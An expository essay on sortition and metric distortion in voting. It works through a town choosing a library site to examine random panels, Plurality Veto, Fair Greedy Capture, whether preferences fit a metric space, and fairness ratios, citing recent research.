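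This ballot needs about 17 trillion traps, one for each way to choose 10 people out of 100. With fewer options, most panels have no trap, and a random panel can do much better. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that with m options, a uniformly random panel achieves an expected ratio of 1 + ε if its size is of the order of

ln(m/ε)/ε²

and that no much smaller panel is enough. The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula.

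The logarithm comes from a standard sampling argument. Suppose option y has r times the social cost of the best option x, and let D be the distance between them. By the triangle inequality, each voter's distance to y minus their distance to x lies between −D and D. A panel of k voters chooses y over x only if this difference averages zero or less among its members. Across the whole population, the average is (SC(y) − SC(x))/n. D is at most the sum of any voter's distances to x and y, so it is also at most (SC(x) + SC(y))/n. The population average is therefore at least sD, where s = (r − 1)/(r + 1). Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of a random sample strays from the population average, and it implies that the panel prefers y with probability at most exp(−k × s²/2).

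For each option at least twice as bad as the best one, s is at least 1/3 and the chance is at most exp(−k/18). A panel of 150 choosing among 20 options therefore has less than half a per cent chance of picking any such option. With 400 options, 204 members give the same assurance, because the bound grows only in proportion to the number of options but shrinks exponentially as members are added. The town can set the size of its panel in January if it has an upper limit on how many plots there will be in June, even if it doesn't know where they will be.

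#### Infinitely many options

If the library can go anywhere on a map, m is infinite and the logarithmic formula is useless. Brustle and colleagues instead bound how far a random panel's choice can be from the best point. Let μ be the average distance from the population to that point. For any T above 2, the panel's choice is within T × μ of the best point with probability at least 1 − δ if the panel has

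k = 2 × ln(1/δ) / ln(T²/(4(T − 1)))

members. This holds in every metric space, even if it has infinitely many points. If the choice is that close, the triangle inequality limits its social cost to 1 + T times the minimum. For a probability of 99 per cent the formula gives these sizes:

| T | Members needed | Limit on the ratio of social costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 4 | 33 | 5 |
| 3 | 79 | 4 |
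| 2.5 | 226 | 3.5 |
| 2.1 | 4,058 | 3.1 |

Very bad outcomes are therefore rare even for small panels, but bringing T close to 2 takes thousands of members. No panel size guarantees T = 2. Brustle and colleagues prove that for any size and any way of deciding, there is a population for which the choice is at least 2μ from the best point with a probability of at least one quarter. For example, if the library has to be in one of two villages of almost equal size, the average distance to the larger village is just under half the distance between them, so the smaller one is slightly more than 2μ away. A panel can hardly tell which village is larger, so it may choose the smaller one. The mistake does little harm here, because both sites have almost the same social cost.

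Brustle and colleagues prove that in a space of limited dimension t, a panel of the order of t × ln(1/ε)/ε² members again achieves an expected ratio of 1 + ε. Here t is the Assouad dimension, which means that a ball of radius R can be covered by at most a constant times (R/r)^t balls of a smaller radius r. For a flat map, t is 2. The panel's choice is almost certainly within a few multiples of μ from the best point, and a limited number of small balls covers that area. The panel only has to judge one point in each small ball correctly, so the number of balls replaces m.

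The example with the traps needs a space of high dimension. With straight-line distances, 100 points that are all equally far apart need at least 99 dimensions. So the town can promise much more if future options will differ from one another in only a few respects. If each new proposal can involve a consideration that no earlier one did, t has no limit, and the guarantee goes back to 3.

### When the proposers see the draw

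The average over the draw doesn't apply when a landowner sees the published list of members and then offers a plot that suits them. If all residents are equally far apart, the good and bad plots from the earlier table exist for every panel, so someone who waits for the result of the draw can force a ratio of 5 − 12k/(n + 2k) whichever panel is drawn.

Whether the bound holds depends on which options proposers can add after the panel is drawn. The proof for fair lotteries compares the panel's choice only with x, and the inequality SC(a) ≤ SC(x) + 2 × (n − k) × M holds for any rival a that the panel prefers. If x is certain to be on the ballot, the panel's choice will therefore have, on average, at most 3 − 2k/n times the social cost of x, even if rivals are added after the draw. For example, a landowner can't break the bound by adding an attractive but badly placed plot. The bound fails when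 the best option is itself new and is proposed only because the panel in office will reject it.

With a fair lottery, the average ratio is at most 5 − 4/n even if the proposer sees the whole list of names before making any offer. This is because SC(a) ≤ 2H + SC(x) for every panel and every pair of plots, and H is on average at most 2 − 2/n times the lowest conceivable social cost.

Larger panels help if the proposers have a limited supply of options. Suppose only 400 plots in the region could ever come up for sale, and an opponent picks the June ballot from them after the panel is drawn. The panel must then compare all of the roughly 80,000 pairs of plots correctly, not just each plot with the best one. By the same sampling argument, about 300 members are enough to keep the chance of a choice twice as bad as the best below 0.5%, compared with 204 if the ballot is independent of the draw.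 The panel size needed depends on how many options the opponent could choose from, which may be far more than the number on the ballot.

Brustle and colleagues use a similar argument for a city that divides a budget among several projects. If residents' costs change smoothly with the amounts, a large enough random panel is almost certain to judge all possible budgets accurately at once, so a proposer gains little by choosing a budget after the panel is drawn.

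Secrecy is an easier defence. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) studies the least predictable lottery that the quotas allow, and mentions that unpredictability makes outside influence such as bribery harder. This protects the panel only until the names come out, so the town would have to close the list of plots before it announces the members, or keep the members anonymous until they vote.

### Spreading the members out

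A good average can also include panels that are bad from the start. Suppose 90 households live in one village and 10 in another, with one plot for sale in each. A uniformly random panel of 10 has a majority from the small village about three times in 100,000. Such a panel would choose a plot with nine times the social cost of the other. The expected ratio is about 1.0003, but the ex post ratio, for the worst possible panel, is 9. With 9,990 households in the large village, the ex post ratio would be 999, so no constant bounds it for a uniform draw.

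Fair Greedy Capture keeps the equal chances but rules out such panels. Ebadian and Micha (2024), in *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation*, designed it to give every group members in proportion to its size. If the panel size k divides the number of residents n, the steps are:

1. Put a ball of radius zero around every resident, and let all the balls grow at the same speed.
2. When a ball contains n/k residents who are not yet in a group, make them a group and set them aside.
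3. Continue until everybody is in one of k groups.
4. Draw one member at random from each group.

Nine groups form in the large village and one in the small village, so every panel has nine members from the large village and one from the small. Each resident is in a group of n/k people and therefore has a k/n chance of a seat, so the bound of 3 − 2k/n still applies.

Caragiannis and colleagues prove that for panels of at least three, the ex post ratio of Fair Greedy Capture is at most 127. This bound is far too large to reassure a town about any particular decision, but it doesn't grow with the number of residents or options. It holds for every panel the procedure can produce and for any options, including those proposed by someone who knows who is on the panel.

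Panels of one or two have no such bound. Suppose 99 residents live in one place and the hundredth lives far away. With a panel of two, one group has 50 of the 99, and the other has the remaining 49 and the distant resident. If the distant resident gets a seat, the vote is a tie, and the panel may choose a plot with 99 times the social cost of the best one. In a panel of three, the other two members would outvote that resident.

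On average, Fair Greedy Capture also gets close to the best option with a panel whose size grows only logarithmically with the number of options, m. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that a panel of order ln(m/ε)/ε³ is enough for a ratio of 1 + ε, somewhat more than for a uniform draw. To provide its ex post guarantee, Fair Greedy Capture needs the distances between all residents, whereas a uniform draw needs only a list of them.

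#### Distances measured in January

Caragiannis and colleagues also simulated panels with records of real people. They used 32,561 entries in Adult, a dataset taken from the US census, and 2,498 Austrian responses to the European Social Survey. They drew 50 panels under each of ten metrics. Adult lists characteristics such as age, education and occupation. Distances based on such records can predict people's costs for a future option only if those characteristics determine what people will want.

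*Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that it may not be possible to choose decision-makers before the options exist. The researchers showed 1,151 people in the UK pairs of hypothetical assembly members and asked which would represent them better. For an assembly on climate change, sharing a respondent's level of concern about the climate mattered more than sharing any demographic characteristic. The researchers then treated the respondents as a pool of volunteers and drew panels from it in several ways. Panels with demographic quotas matched the pool's spread of climate concern no better than uniformly random panels, and adding quotas for party support helped little. Quotas for climate concern made the match substantially closer.

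An organiser who knows in January that the June decision will be about the climate can ask people about it. If the subject is unknown, the organiser can't know which questions to ask, and Fair Greedy Capture may spread the panel members evenly over characteristics that turn out not to matter. The constant of 127 would then apply to the wrong distances. A uniform draw doesn't use distances, so its bounds hold for whichever distances turn out to be the right ones. A plain lottery is therefore safer when the subject is unforeseen, even though it occasionally produces a bad panel.

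### One panel after another

Some citizens' assemblies are permanent, such as the Ostbelgien Model, which the German-speaking community of Belgium established in 2019 with a standing council and panels whose members change. Kalaycı and Micha (2026), in *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies*, ask whether a series of panels can represent groups that are too small for a seat on each one. In their example, four groups make up a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth of the population. A panel of four can give two seats to the largest group, one to the next largest and one to either of the small groups, so two successive panels can give each small group a turn.

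They consider a group large enough for q seats to be represented if q panel members are each close to someone in the group, meaning within a constant multiple of the greatest distance between any two people in the group. For panels of equal size, they use Fair Greedy Capture to select everyone who will ever serve, then divide those people among the panels. The multiple is 6 for all the panels taken together and 26 for each panel separately, and every resident has the same chance of serving.

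It is harder to make the panels representative at every stage, so that the first two together, the first three together and so on are also balanced. Kalaycı and Micha can satisfy a weaker condition, that every large enough group has one nearby representative, for each panel and each stage, but with a multiple that roughly quadruples with each panel in the series. If they drop the condition on individual panels, a constant multiple is enough for every stage. It is not known whether a constant multiple is possible for both the individual panels and the stages.

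These results bound the distance between a group and its representatives, not the social cost of the panels' decisions. If a town expects a new decision every year, the bound of 3 − 2k/n already applies to each panel separately, provided that every resident has an equal chance of a seat and the year's options do not depend on who is drawn.

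## Is it reasonable to place voters and all possible options in one metric space?

Every bound so far relies on the triangle inequality. Walking distances to a library satisfy it, but for candidates, policies and options that nobody has thought of yet, it is an assumption about how different people's likes and dislikes are related.

### Any set of rankings fits some metric

Placing voters and options in one metric space doesn't restrict how people can rank a list of options, as Anshelevich and colleagues proved. For example, suppose three voters rank A, B and C in a cycle, so that the first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. These rankings fit a metric space in which each voter is 1.2 from their first choice, 1.5 from their second and 1.8 from their third, and any two voters, and any two options, are 1.5 apart. Any two of these distances add up to at least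 2.4 and none exceeds 1.8, so the triangle inequality holds.

The triangle inequality holds whenever all distances are between 1 and 2, because any two of them add up to at least 2 and the third is at most 2. With m options on the ballot, a voter's kth choice can be at distance 1 + k/m from the voter, so any set of rankings fits some metric space. Options that appear later fit too, because wherever a voter ranks a new option, there is a number between the distances of its two neighbours. So the voters' rankings can never show that the assumption is false, however many votes the town holds on plots.

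The bound for a voting rule holds in every metric space that fits the rankings, and Cai and colleagues argue that this robustness matters more than the realism of any particular space. Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier*, concede that spatial models can't capture most real decisions perfectly, but consider good performance in every metric space a strong guarantee in itself. This defence covers only rules that use nothing but rankings. It doesn't cover a town that picks the best front door from a map, because that choice depends on one particular metric being right.

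Votes can contradict the assumption of a single metric space if the options are the voters' own ideal points. Suppose Ann prefers Bob's plan to Carol's, Bob prefers Carol's to Ann's, and Carol prefers Ann's to Bob's. If costs are distances between people, the distance from Ann to Bob must be less than that from Ann to Carol, which must be less than that from Bob to Carol, which must be less than that from Ann to Bob, and this is impossible. Distances are the same in both directions, but Ann may dislike Bob's plan more than Bob dislikes Ann's. The three voters and their plans can still fit into a metric space if each person's favourite plan has a cost above zero, but the bound for drawing a plan by lot then rises from 2 − 2/n to 3 − 2/n.

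### Comparing one voter's costs with another's

Rankings of ordinary options can't refute the assumption, so its content must lie in the sizes of the costs. Take any two voters i and j and any two options x and y. Going from i to x by way of y and j gives

d(i, x) ≤ d(i, y) + d(j, y) + d(j, x)

A table of voters' costs fits into a metric space exactly when it passes this test for every two voters and every two options. If it does, the distance between any two points can be defined as the length of the shortest route between them that alternates between voters and options.

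On the street, the household at 3 has a cost of 2 for Middle and 7 for East, and a household at 4 has costs of 1 and 6. These costs pass the test, since 7 is at most 2 + 1 + 6. Suppose somebody in the household at 3 has a bad hip, which doubles its costs to 4 and 14. The test now fails, because 14 is more than 4 + 1 + 6. No metric space contains these costs, although the household's ranking hasn't changed.

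Moving one term to the left gives

d(i, x) − d(i, y) ≤ d(j, x) + d(j, y)

The left side is the strength of voter i's preference for y over x. If that preference is strong, every other voter must have a high cost for at least one of the two. Real decisions often violate this. Suppose a hundred people choose between two halls, one with steps and one with a ramp. Ninety-nine of them have a cost of 0 for the hall with steps and 0.01 for the other, which is slightly farther away. The hundredth uses a wheelchair and has a cost of 10 for the hall with steps and 0 for the one with the ramp. Plurality Veto elects the hall with steps, as does any other rule that follows an almost unanimous vote. That hall's social cost is 10, about ten times the other hall's 0.99, although Plurality Veto has a distortion of at most 3 in every metric space.

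Surveys suggest that voters commonly differ in how much weight they give each issue. *Ideological proximity, issue importance, and vote choice* (2022) found that for some American voters, closeness to a candidate on an issue they consider extremely important matters about as much as a mild attachment to a party. If one voter cares only about access and another only about distance, their costs generally won't fit into one metric space.

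Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues, in *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation*, call the metric assumption "arguably difficult to justify in most domains of interest". Their own analysis averages over random utilities, with every voter's values drawn independently from one distribution. This assumption is also restrictive, because once the rankings are fixed, the strength of one voter's preferences carries no information about anyone else's.

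A better reply to the objection is that the bounds weaken gradually when the assumption is only roughly true. Suppose voter i's real cost for x, written c(i, x), is always between a metric distance d(i, x) and r times that distance. This covers voters who feel the same distance up to r times as strongly as others, and voters who weigh issues differently by a factor of up to r. The test then holds with an extra factor:

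c(i, x) ≤ r × (c(i, y) + c(j, y) + c(j, x))

Plurality Veto matches each voter v with a partner u, whose favourite t(u) voter v likes no more than the winner W. If x is the best option on the ballot, this gives

c(v, W) ≤ c(v, t(u)) ≤ r × (c(v, x) + c(u, x) + c(u, t(u))) ≤ r × (c(v, x) + 2 × c(u, x))

Summing over all voters gives a bound of 3r. If sensitivities differ by at most a factor of two, the winner's social cost is at most six times the minimum. For the two halls, r would have to be at least 1,000, so the bound would be useless.

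Equal scales can also be defended as fair. Charikar and colleagues observe that a common ranking format gives each voter equal power in a sense, and self-reported costs would reward exaggeration. But someone who takes this view can no longer claim that the bound limits how much people actually suffer from the result.

### When every option is about equally far away

If all distances are between 1 and 2, no option has more than twice the social cost of any other, even if every voter ranks it last, so a bound of 3 adds nothing. An even less informative space fits every set of rankings if voters may rank equally distant options in any order, as the definition of distortion allows. *Recognising Multidimensional Euclidean Preferences* (2016) describes this space, which has all the voters at the centre of a sphere and all the options on its surface. Every option then has the same social cost, so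 every voting rule picks an optimal one.

Adding a constant to every cost has a similar effect. If everyone's cost for each hall rises by 5, the costs pass the test for a metric space, but the social cost of the hall with steps is now only 1.02 times that of the other. The person in the wheelchair is no better off, so the ratio is informative only if a cost of zero has a real meaning.

Distances can also become nearly equal without any such adjustment when there are many dimensions. Suppose each voter and each option is a random list of answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A voter disagrees with a typical option on about 500 questions, and with 95 per cent of the options on between 469 and 531.

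With three options, a plane is enough to represent any set of strict rankings. If the options are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the three lines of points equally far from two corners cut the plane into six regions, one for each possible ranking, and each voter goes into the region that matches theirs. Bogomolnaia and Laslier (2004), in *Euclidean preferences*, proved that with straight-line distances, n voters and m options need at most n or m − 1 dimensions, whichever is smaller. If voters can be indifferent between options, some sets of rankings need that many. For strict rankings, Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre (2022), in *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model*, note that the number needed in the worst case is either the same or the smaller of n − 1 and m − 1. Which of the two is correct is an open problem, according to the survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational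 Social Choice* (2022).

One construction gives each voter an axis. Voter i is a distance c from the origin along axis i, and each option's coordinate on that axis is minus its place in voter i's ranking. *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms* (Zeitlin and Coupette, 2025) extends the theorem to distances that replace the squares in Pythagoras's formula with another power greater than 1, and gives a formula for a value of c that always works. City-block distance, where the power is 1, needs a different construction, which earlier research had supplied. For 100 voters, five options and straight-line distances, c can be 1,187, which puts every voter between 1,188 and 1,194 away from every option. This space reproduces the rankings, but the voters in it hardly care which option wins because all the options are almost equally far from them.

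The true distances need not look like this. The same rankings fit spaces in which costs differ greatly, and the bound of 3 is useful in those. If the costs are nearly equal, a weak guarantee does little harm, since any choice is almost as good as the best.

### New options that split people who looked alike

On the street map, the two households at 4 are equally far from every possible plot, but a proposal may involve more than a location. Suppose someone suggests opening the library on Sundays, which one of the two households wants and everybody else opposes. Each household finds the wrong opening hours as bad as walking an extra two kilometres, so they add 20 to its distance from a proposal. The two households at 4 were therefore at least 20 apart even before anyone suggested Sunday opening, but the street map showed only their locations.

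The theorems still hold because they concern the true distances, which already included Sunday opening before anybody had thought of it. But a choice based on the map can go wrong. On the map, both households at 4 have the best ideal point, with a total distance of 12. If the town adopts the plan of the household that wants Sunday opening, the social cost is 12 + 4 × 20 = 92. The other household's plan has a social cost of 12 + 20 = 32, the lowest possible. The ratio is 2.875, well above the limit of 1.6 that applies to the best ideal point of five voters. Drawing a household by lot doesn't use the map, so errors in the map can't affect it. The average social cost is then 47.2, or 1.475 times the minimum, which is within the limit.

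Likewise, other guarantees that need only rankings or a plain lottery still hold when the measured distances are wrong, while those that rely on the measurements, such as the ex post guarantee of Fair Greedy Capture, can fail. Moderate errors do limited damage. If the true distances are never smaller than the measured ones and never more than λ times as large, the ideal point that looks best by the measured distances has a social cost of at most λ × (2 − 2/n) times the minimum. No λ is large enough for the households at 4, because their measured distance is zero and their true distance is not.

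Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, shows how this can happen in practice. Volunteers write notes on misleading posts, and X publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. To identify them, the system places every rater on a single axis. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted its basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second, largely independent axis, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Raters with the same politics can be far apart on it. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5 per cent of those closest to neutral on the second axis and 11.7 per cent of those farthest from it. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. The model multiplies the positions of raters and notes instead of measuring the distance between them, so the study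 is evidence about the number of dimensions and not about the triangle inequality.

The study also suggests that a new topic does not necessarily add a new dimension. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted a second dimension without any notes on COVID or Ukraine, and it still helped predict how raters judged those notes. They don't establish that this dimension is trust in institutions. Organisers who measure disagreement on many past subjects may already have some information about how people would disagree on subjects that nobody has raised.

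If people describe options in words, a text embedding can estimate a new option's position before anyone votes on it, by mapping similar statements to nearby points. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, tested whether these distances match people's preferences on 11 datasets from online deliberations, with 1,462 participants. When a participant had rated two statements differently, four standard embeddings placed the preferred one closer to the participant's own text 58 to 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

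Blair and colleagues then rewrote participants' texts in two ways, once with the same opinion in different words and once with the opposite opinion in similar words. The embeddings placed the version with the same opinion closer to the original in only 6 to 48 per cent of cases. Changing "legal" to "illegal", for example, barely moves a statement but reverses its meaning. Training on such examples improved the predictions. Using participants' votes to learn which directions in the space mattered for a topic worked better still, but this method requires votes on that topic.

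### Voters who change their minds

The household that wanted Sunday opening hadn't moved; the proposal only revealed its position. But a new option can also change what people want. After seeing a design for a library with a glass roof, residents may find every older design dull, even those they used to like. In the model, these residents have moved away from the older options. The bound for a fixed voting rule still holds, as it does after any other move.

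A site that the town chose earlier keeps a weaker guarantee. Suppose its social cost was at most ρ times that of any other option, and then every voter moves by at most δ. No voter's cost for any option changes by more than δ, so for every option x

new average cost of the site ≤ ρ × (new average cost of x) + (1 + ρ) × δ

If ρ is 2 and nobody moves by more than the equivalent of 100 metres, the average cost is at most 300 metres more than twice the minimum.

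Panel members hear evidence that the public doesn't, so their positions may move while the public's stay the same. If no member moves by more than δ, the panel's choice is on average at most 2δ farther from the members' original positions than the best option is. The bound on the public's average distance from the chosen option then rises by at most 2δ. If the whole public would have moved in the same way after hearing the evidence, the organisers may prefer to measure distances from those informed positions, and then the original bound applies.

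### How well do spatial models fit real voters?

Most tests examine a much more restrictive assumption than the triangle inequality, that voters and candidates can be placed on a line or in a space with few dimensions and straight-line distances. *Euclidean Revealed Preferences* used data from three national elections to test whether Americans vote for the nearest candidate, and strongly rejected the model in all three. Zeitlin and Coupette cite a growing body of work that finds such models fit poorly even in politics. Thorburn and colleagues proved that when there are few dimensions compared with the numbers of voters and options, almost all possible sets of rankings cannot be represented exactly. But their result counts every set of rankings equally, and real rankings are far from random.

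A common repair adds valence, a quality such as competence that every voter values. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Multidimensional Spatial Models of Elections* (Azrieli, 2010) describes models in which a voter's utility depends on the distance to the candidate's policy plus a valence score on which all voters agree. These preferences fit a metric space, though not the simple straight-line model. If a candidate's valence is 3 below that of the best candidate, every voter's distance to that candidate rises by 3, as if the candidate were a library at the end of a private driveway of length 3. The triangle inequality still holds, so evidence against the simple model doesn't count against bounds that need only that inequality.

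Recent studies also find that one dimension is too few. In *Issue-Specific Polarization and Cohesion in a Multi-Party Legislature* (2026), two standard methods for placing members of the Korean National Assembly on a line positioned the same parties inconsistently. *Multivariate MRP* (2025) warns that a single scale can confuse moderates with people who hold extreme views in unusual combinations. For Community Notes, a second axis improved predictions of held-out ratings, and a third added little.

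Measurements that find few dimensions may be misleading. Andreou and Sirivianos cite earlier research that found that when parties are strongly polarised, legislators vote along party lines even if they differ on several underlying issues. An electorate can therefore look one-dimensional until somebody proposes an option on which the parties have not taken sides. This weakens every guarantee that assumes voters and options lie on a line or plane, such as the ratio of 1.363 for the best voter's position and the guarantee that small panels suffice in spaces with few dimensions.

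Some evidence supports placing voters and options in one space. Charikar and colleagues cite a finding that spatial models can be more accurate than other models of preference. Ebadian, Halpern and Micha, in *Metric Distortion with Elicited Pairwise Comparisons*, point to Polis, a platform that places participants and their comments in a common space where people are more likely to approve of comments near them. Blair and colleagues report that an ideal-point model describes the preferences in their deliberation data well, though their model uses squared distance as the cost. Squared distances give the same rankings as distances but satisfy the triangle inequality only up to a factor of two, so a good fit to people's choices does not show that their costs are distances.

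People also differ in how closely their choices fit the model. Goldberg and Lefevere, in *The role of policy extremity in issue voting*, analysed survey data from 7,323 voters in ten countries at the 2019 European Parliament elections. Voters with extreme positions on an issue were more likely than moderates to choose a party close to them. Goldberg and Lefevere suggest that this is partly because extreme voters know more about where parties stand and have fewer parties close to them.

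Lack of knowledge is a particular problem for new options. *Vote choice under certainty, risk, and uncertainty* (Tiemann 2025) reports survey experiments in which voters were indifferent between a party with a precise position and one with a known range of possible positions, but avoided parties whose positions they were uncertain about. Tiemann also notes that many citizens don't know their own ideal points. A voter may therefore rank an unfamiliar option below a familiar one that is farther away, which the definition of distortion doesn't allow.

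The bound also weakens gradually here. Suppose voters sometimes rank a farther option above a nearer one, but only if it is at most γ times as far away. In the proof for Plurality Veto, voter v's distance to the winner is then at most γ times v's distance to t(u), and u's distance to t(u) is at most γ times u's distance to x. The bound of 3 becomes γ × (2 + γ), which is 5.25 for γ = 1.5 and 8 for γ = 2.

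Some voters don't rank unfamiliar options. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) builds election models from the Cooperative Election Study, an American survey, and lets voters leave candidates off their ballots. In an earlier spatial model, candidates had a much stronger incentive to move to the centre under Condorcet methods, which elect a Condorcet winner if there is one, than under instant-runoff voting, the single-winner form of the single transferable vote. With incomplete ballots, most of that difference disappeared. The study doesn't claim that even its own models capture real preferences. Those may not be close to single-peaked, which would mean that support falls steadily on either side of a voter's favourite position.

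## Is a worst-case ratio the right thing to promise?

Even if all voters and options lie in one metric space, the town doesn't have to judge its decisions by distortion. It could aim for good results on average, or limit how far the worst-off household has to walk.

To average over next year's plots, the town would need to know how likely each possible plot is to come up for sale, and nobody can know that for options not yet thought of. If the town adopts a rule that does well on typical ballots, a landowner can also study the rule and offer an untypical plot. A bound that covers every possible ballot would still hold in that case.

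Researchers can also use distortion to rank voting rules, which they often couldn't do with older theory. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can meet a short list of modest-looking requirements. Cai and colleagues point out that such theorems offer less guidance on which rules are better. They add that successive improvements in distortion required new voting rules, which often revealed simple ideas that might otherwise have been missed.

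### A random dictator scores as well as the best deterministic rule

Ranking voting rules by distortion can give an order that looks wrong. Random dictatorship has a bound of 3, like Plurality Veto, while Copeland's rule has a bound of 5. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Goyal and Sarmasarkar, 2024) finds this at odds with the usual view of these rules, since Copeland's rule uses every voter's ranking and always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, while random dictatorship uses only one voter's ranking.

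Plurality Veto's bound of 3 holds for every outcome, but random dictatorship's bound of 3 holds only on average over the draw. In the earlier vote between X and W, random dictatorship elects W whenever it draws the one dissenter among the hundred voters, and W's social cost is 199 times that of X.

Kizilkaya and Kempe (2022), in *PluralityVeto*, connect the two rules by stopping the vetoes after k turns and drawing the winner with probabilities proportional to the remaining points. This is random dictatorship when k = 0 and Plurality Veto when k = n − 1. The expected distortion is at most 3 for every k, but stopping later leaves less to chance. In the example, W starts with one point out of a hundred and has none left once any two voters have cast their vetoes, so its chance of winning falls from 1 per cent to zero. A town that dislikes random dictatorship can therefore keep the bound of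 3 and add a second requirement, such as a limit on squared distortion or on the worst outcome of the draw.

A guarantee can also cover a second model, in which voters' values need not come from a metric but each voter's values add up to 1. In that model, the distortion of random dictatorship grows in proportion to m^1.5 for m options, while the best lotteries achieve about √m. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) presents a lottery whose distortion is within a logarithmic factor of √m in that model and can be made arbitrarily close to 3 in metric spaces.

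Two deterministic rules with the same bound can behave very differently on the same ballots. *Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information* (Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos, 2022) gives an example, shown here with 100 voters. Ninety-nine voters each have a different favourite and rank option A second. The last voter ranks A last. At least 98 voters prefer A to any given rival, so A's social cost is at most about 1.04 (2/0.98 − 1) times the minimum. Plurality Veto can't elect A, because nobody ranks it first, and every other option can have 2.96 times the social cost of A.

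They compare such rules with one that computes a separate guarantee for each ballot. For every option, this rule finds the largest ratio possible under any metric consistent with the rankings, then elects the option whose largest ratio is smallest. The unknown distances have to satisfy only linear constraints, so a computer can find these ratios by linear programming. The winner's ratio is never above 3, and the town could publish the ratio for the actual ballot alongside the winner.

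### Voters who make random mistakes

Plurality Veto's bound weakens gradually if voters only confuse options at similar distances. It is less robust if a voter can make any mistake with some small probability.

In one version of Goyal and Sarmasarkar's model, a voter's chance of naming an option first is proportional to 1 divided by the square of its distance. Suppose every household is 1 away from a good plot and 10 away from each of a hundred remote plots. A household is a hundred times as likely to name the good plot as any particular remote one, so it names one of the hundred remote plots half the time. Random dictatorship then has an expected ratio of (1 + 10)/2, or 5.5. Copeland's rule elects the good plot, because it beats each remote plot with 99 per cent of the votes in a majority vote.

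In large electorates with this kind of error, Goyal and Sarmasarkar prove that Copeland's distortion is at most 2 for any number of options. The distortion of random dictatorship grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options, and that of Plurality Veto at least as fast as the cube root. The constant of 3 for ballots of unknown length therefore depends on voters ranking accurately.

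In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) rank the rules in a similar order without using a metric. Each voter values each option between 0 and 1, and a parameter β measures how accurately voters rank the options. With β = 5, a voter ranks an option worth 1 above one worth 0 about 99.3 per cent of the time, and both Copeland's rule and the Borda rule have distortion of at most 5.07 for any number of options. Random dictatorship's distortion grows in proportion to the number of options, and Plurality Veto's grows at least as fast as the logarithm of that number. Greater accuracy makes the Copeland and Borda bounds worse, because the rankings reflect how strongly people feel only through voters' errors.

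The town can rely on these results without knowing anything about the options, but it has to know how voters err. The model assumes that errors are independent from one voter to the next, so it doesn't cover a brochure that misleads the whole town about one plot.

### Where zero lies

Suppose the town also counts the time that households spend inside the library, and that this is worth a walk of one kilometre to each of them. Every cost rises by 10, and every total by 50:

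| Site | Total walk | Total with time inside | Ratio to Middle before | Ratio to Middle after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 30 | 80 | 2.31 | 1.27 |
| East | 20 | 70 | 1.54 | 1.11 |
| Middle | 13 | 63 | 1 | 1 |

No household's preferences have changed, and the households' total distance to West is still 17 more than to Middle. As Seddighin and Seddighin note, adding the same amount to every distance preserves both the triangle inequality and the rankings. A large enough addition brings the ratio as close to 1 as one likes.

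Subtracting the same amount c from every cost has a limit, because the costs must still satisfy the metric-space condition d(i, x) ≤ d(i, y) + d(j, y) + d(j, x), and the subtraction lowers the left side by c and the right side by 3c. On the street, the household at 10 has costs of 10 for West and 0 for East, and the household at 3 has costs of 7 for East and 3 for West. Since 10 = 0 + 7 + 3, nothing can be subtracted, so the street's ratios are the largest that any choice of zero allows. The metric assumption therefore limits where zero can lie.

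If people's true costs fit a metric space only after an addition of c, a rule with distortion 3 still guarantees

average cost of the winner ≤ 3 × (average cost of x) + 2c

for every option x on the ballot. In the vote between the hall with steps and the hall with a ramp, c has to be about 5, so the formula allows an average cost of about 10, although the actual average is 0.1. The guarantee is useful only if c is small compared with the costs that matter.

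A walk has a natural zero, but the meaning of zero cost is much less clear for a candidate. The town could avoid the problem by promising a limit on the difference in cost instead. If the chosen site is a Condorcet winner, at most half the households are farther from it than from any given rival, and by at most D, the distance between the two sites. The average walk is then at most D/2 longer than the average walk to the rival. But this promise requires a limit on D before anybody knows the options. For plots on a one-kilometre street, D is at most a kilometre, but for policies there may be no known limit. Promising a ratio requires no such limit, because the ratio stays the same if all distances double.

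#### A low ratio on a poor ballot

Ratios from different ballots are not comparable either. If the ballot lists only West, the ratio is 1 and the total walk is 30. If it lists all three plots and the town chooses East, the ratio is worse, at 1.54, even though the total walk falls to 20. An official judged only by ratios would therefore have an incentive to keep good plots off the ballot. This is a reason to prefer a benchmark that includes every point of the space wherever such a guarantee is possible.

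### Who bears the cost

Goel, Hulett and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Relating Metric Distortion and Fairness of Social Choice Rules*, consider two people and two options. The first option costs them 1 and 3, and the second costs them 2 each. Both have a social cost of 4, but most people would call the second fairer.

For each number k, we can divide the total of the k largest costs under the chosen option by the smallest such total under any option. The fairness ratio is the highest of these figures. With k = 1 it compares the worst-off voters, and with k = n, the number of voters, it compares social costs. An option with distortion D provably has a fairness ratio of less than D + 2.

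The proof is short for k = 1. Let f be the largest cost under the chosen option c, and let w be the voter who bears it. Let g be the largest cost under the rival o that is best for the worst-off. For any other voter v,

f ≤ d(w, o) + d(v, o) + d(v, c) ≤ 2g + d(v, c)

so v's cost for c is at least f − 2g. If one voter is very far from c, everybody else must be fairly far from it too, unless g is large. Adding up all the costs gives SC(c) ≥ n × f − 2 × (n − 1) × g, while SC(o) is at most n × g. Dividing one by the other yields

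f/g ≤ SC(c)/SC(o) + 2 − 2/n

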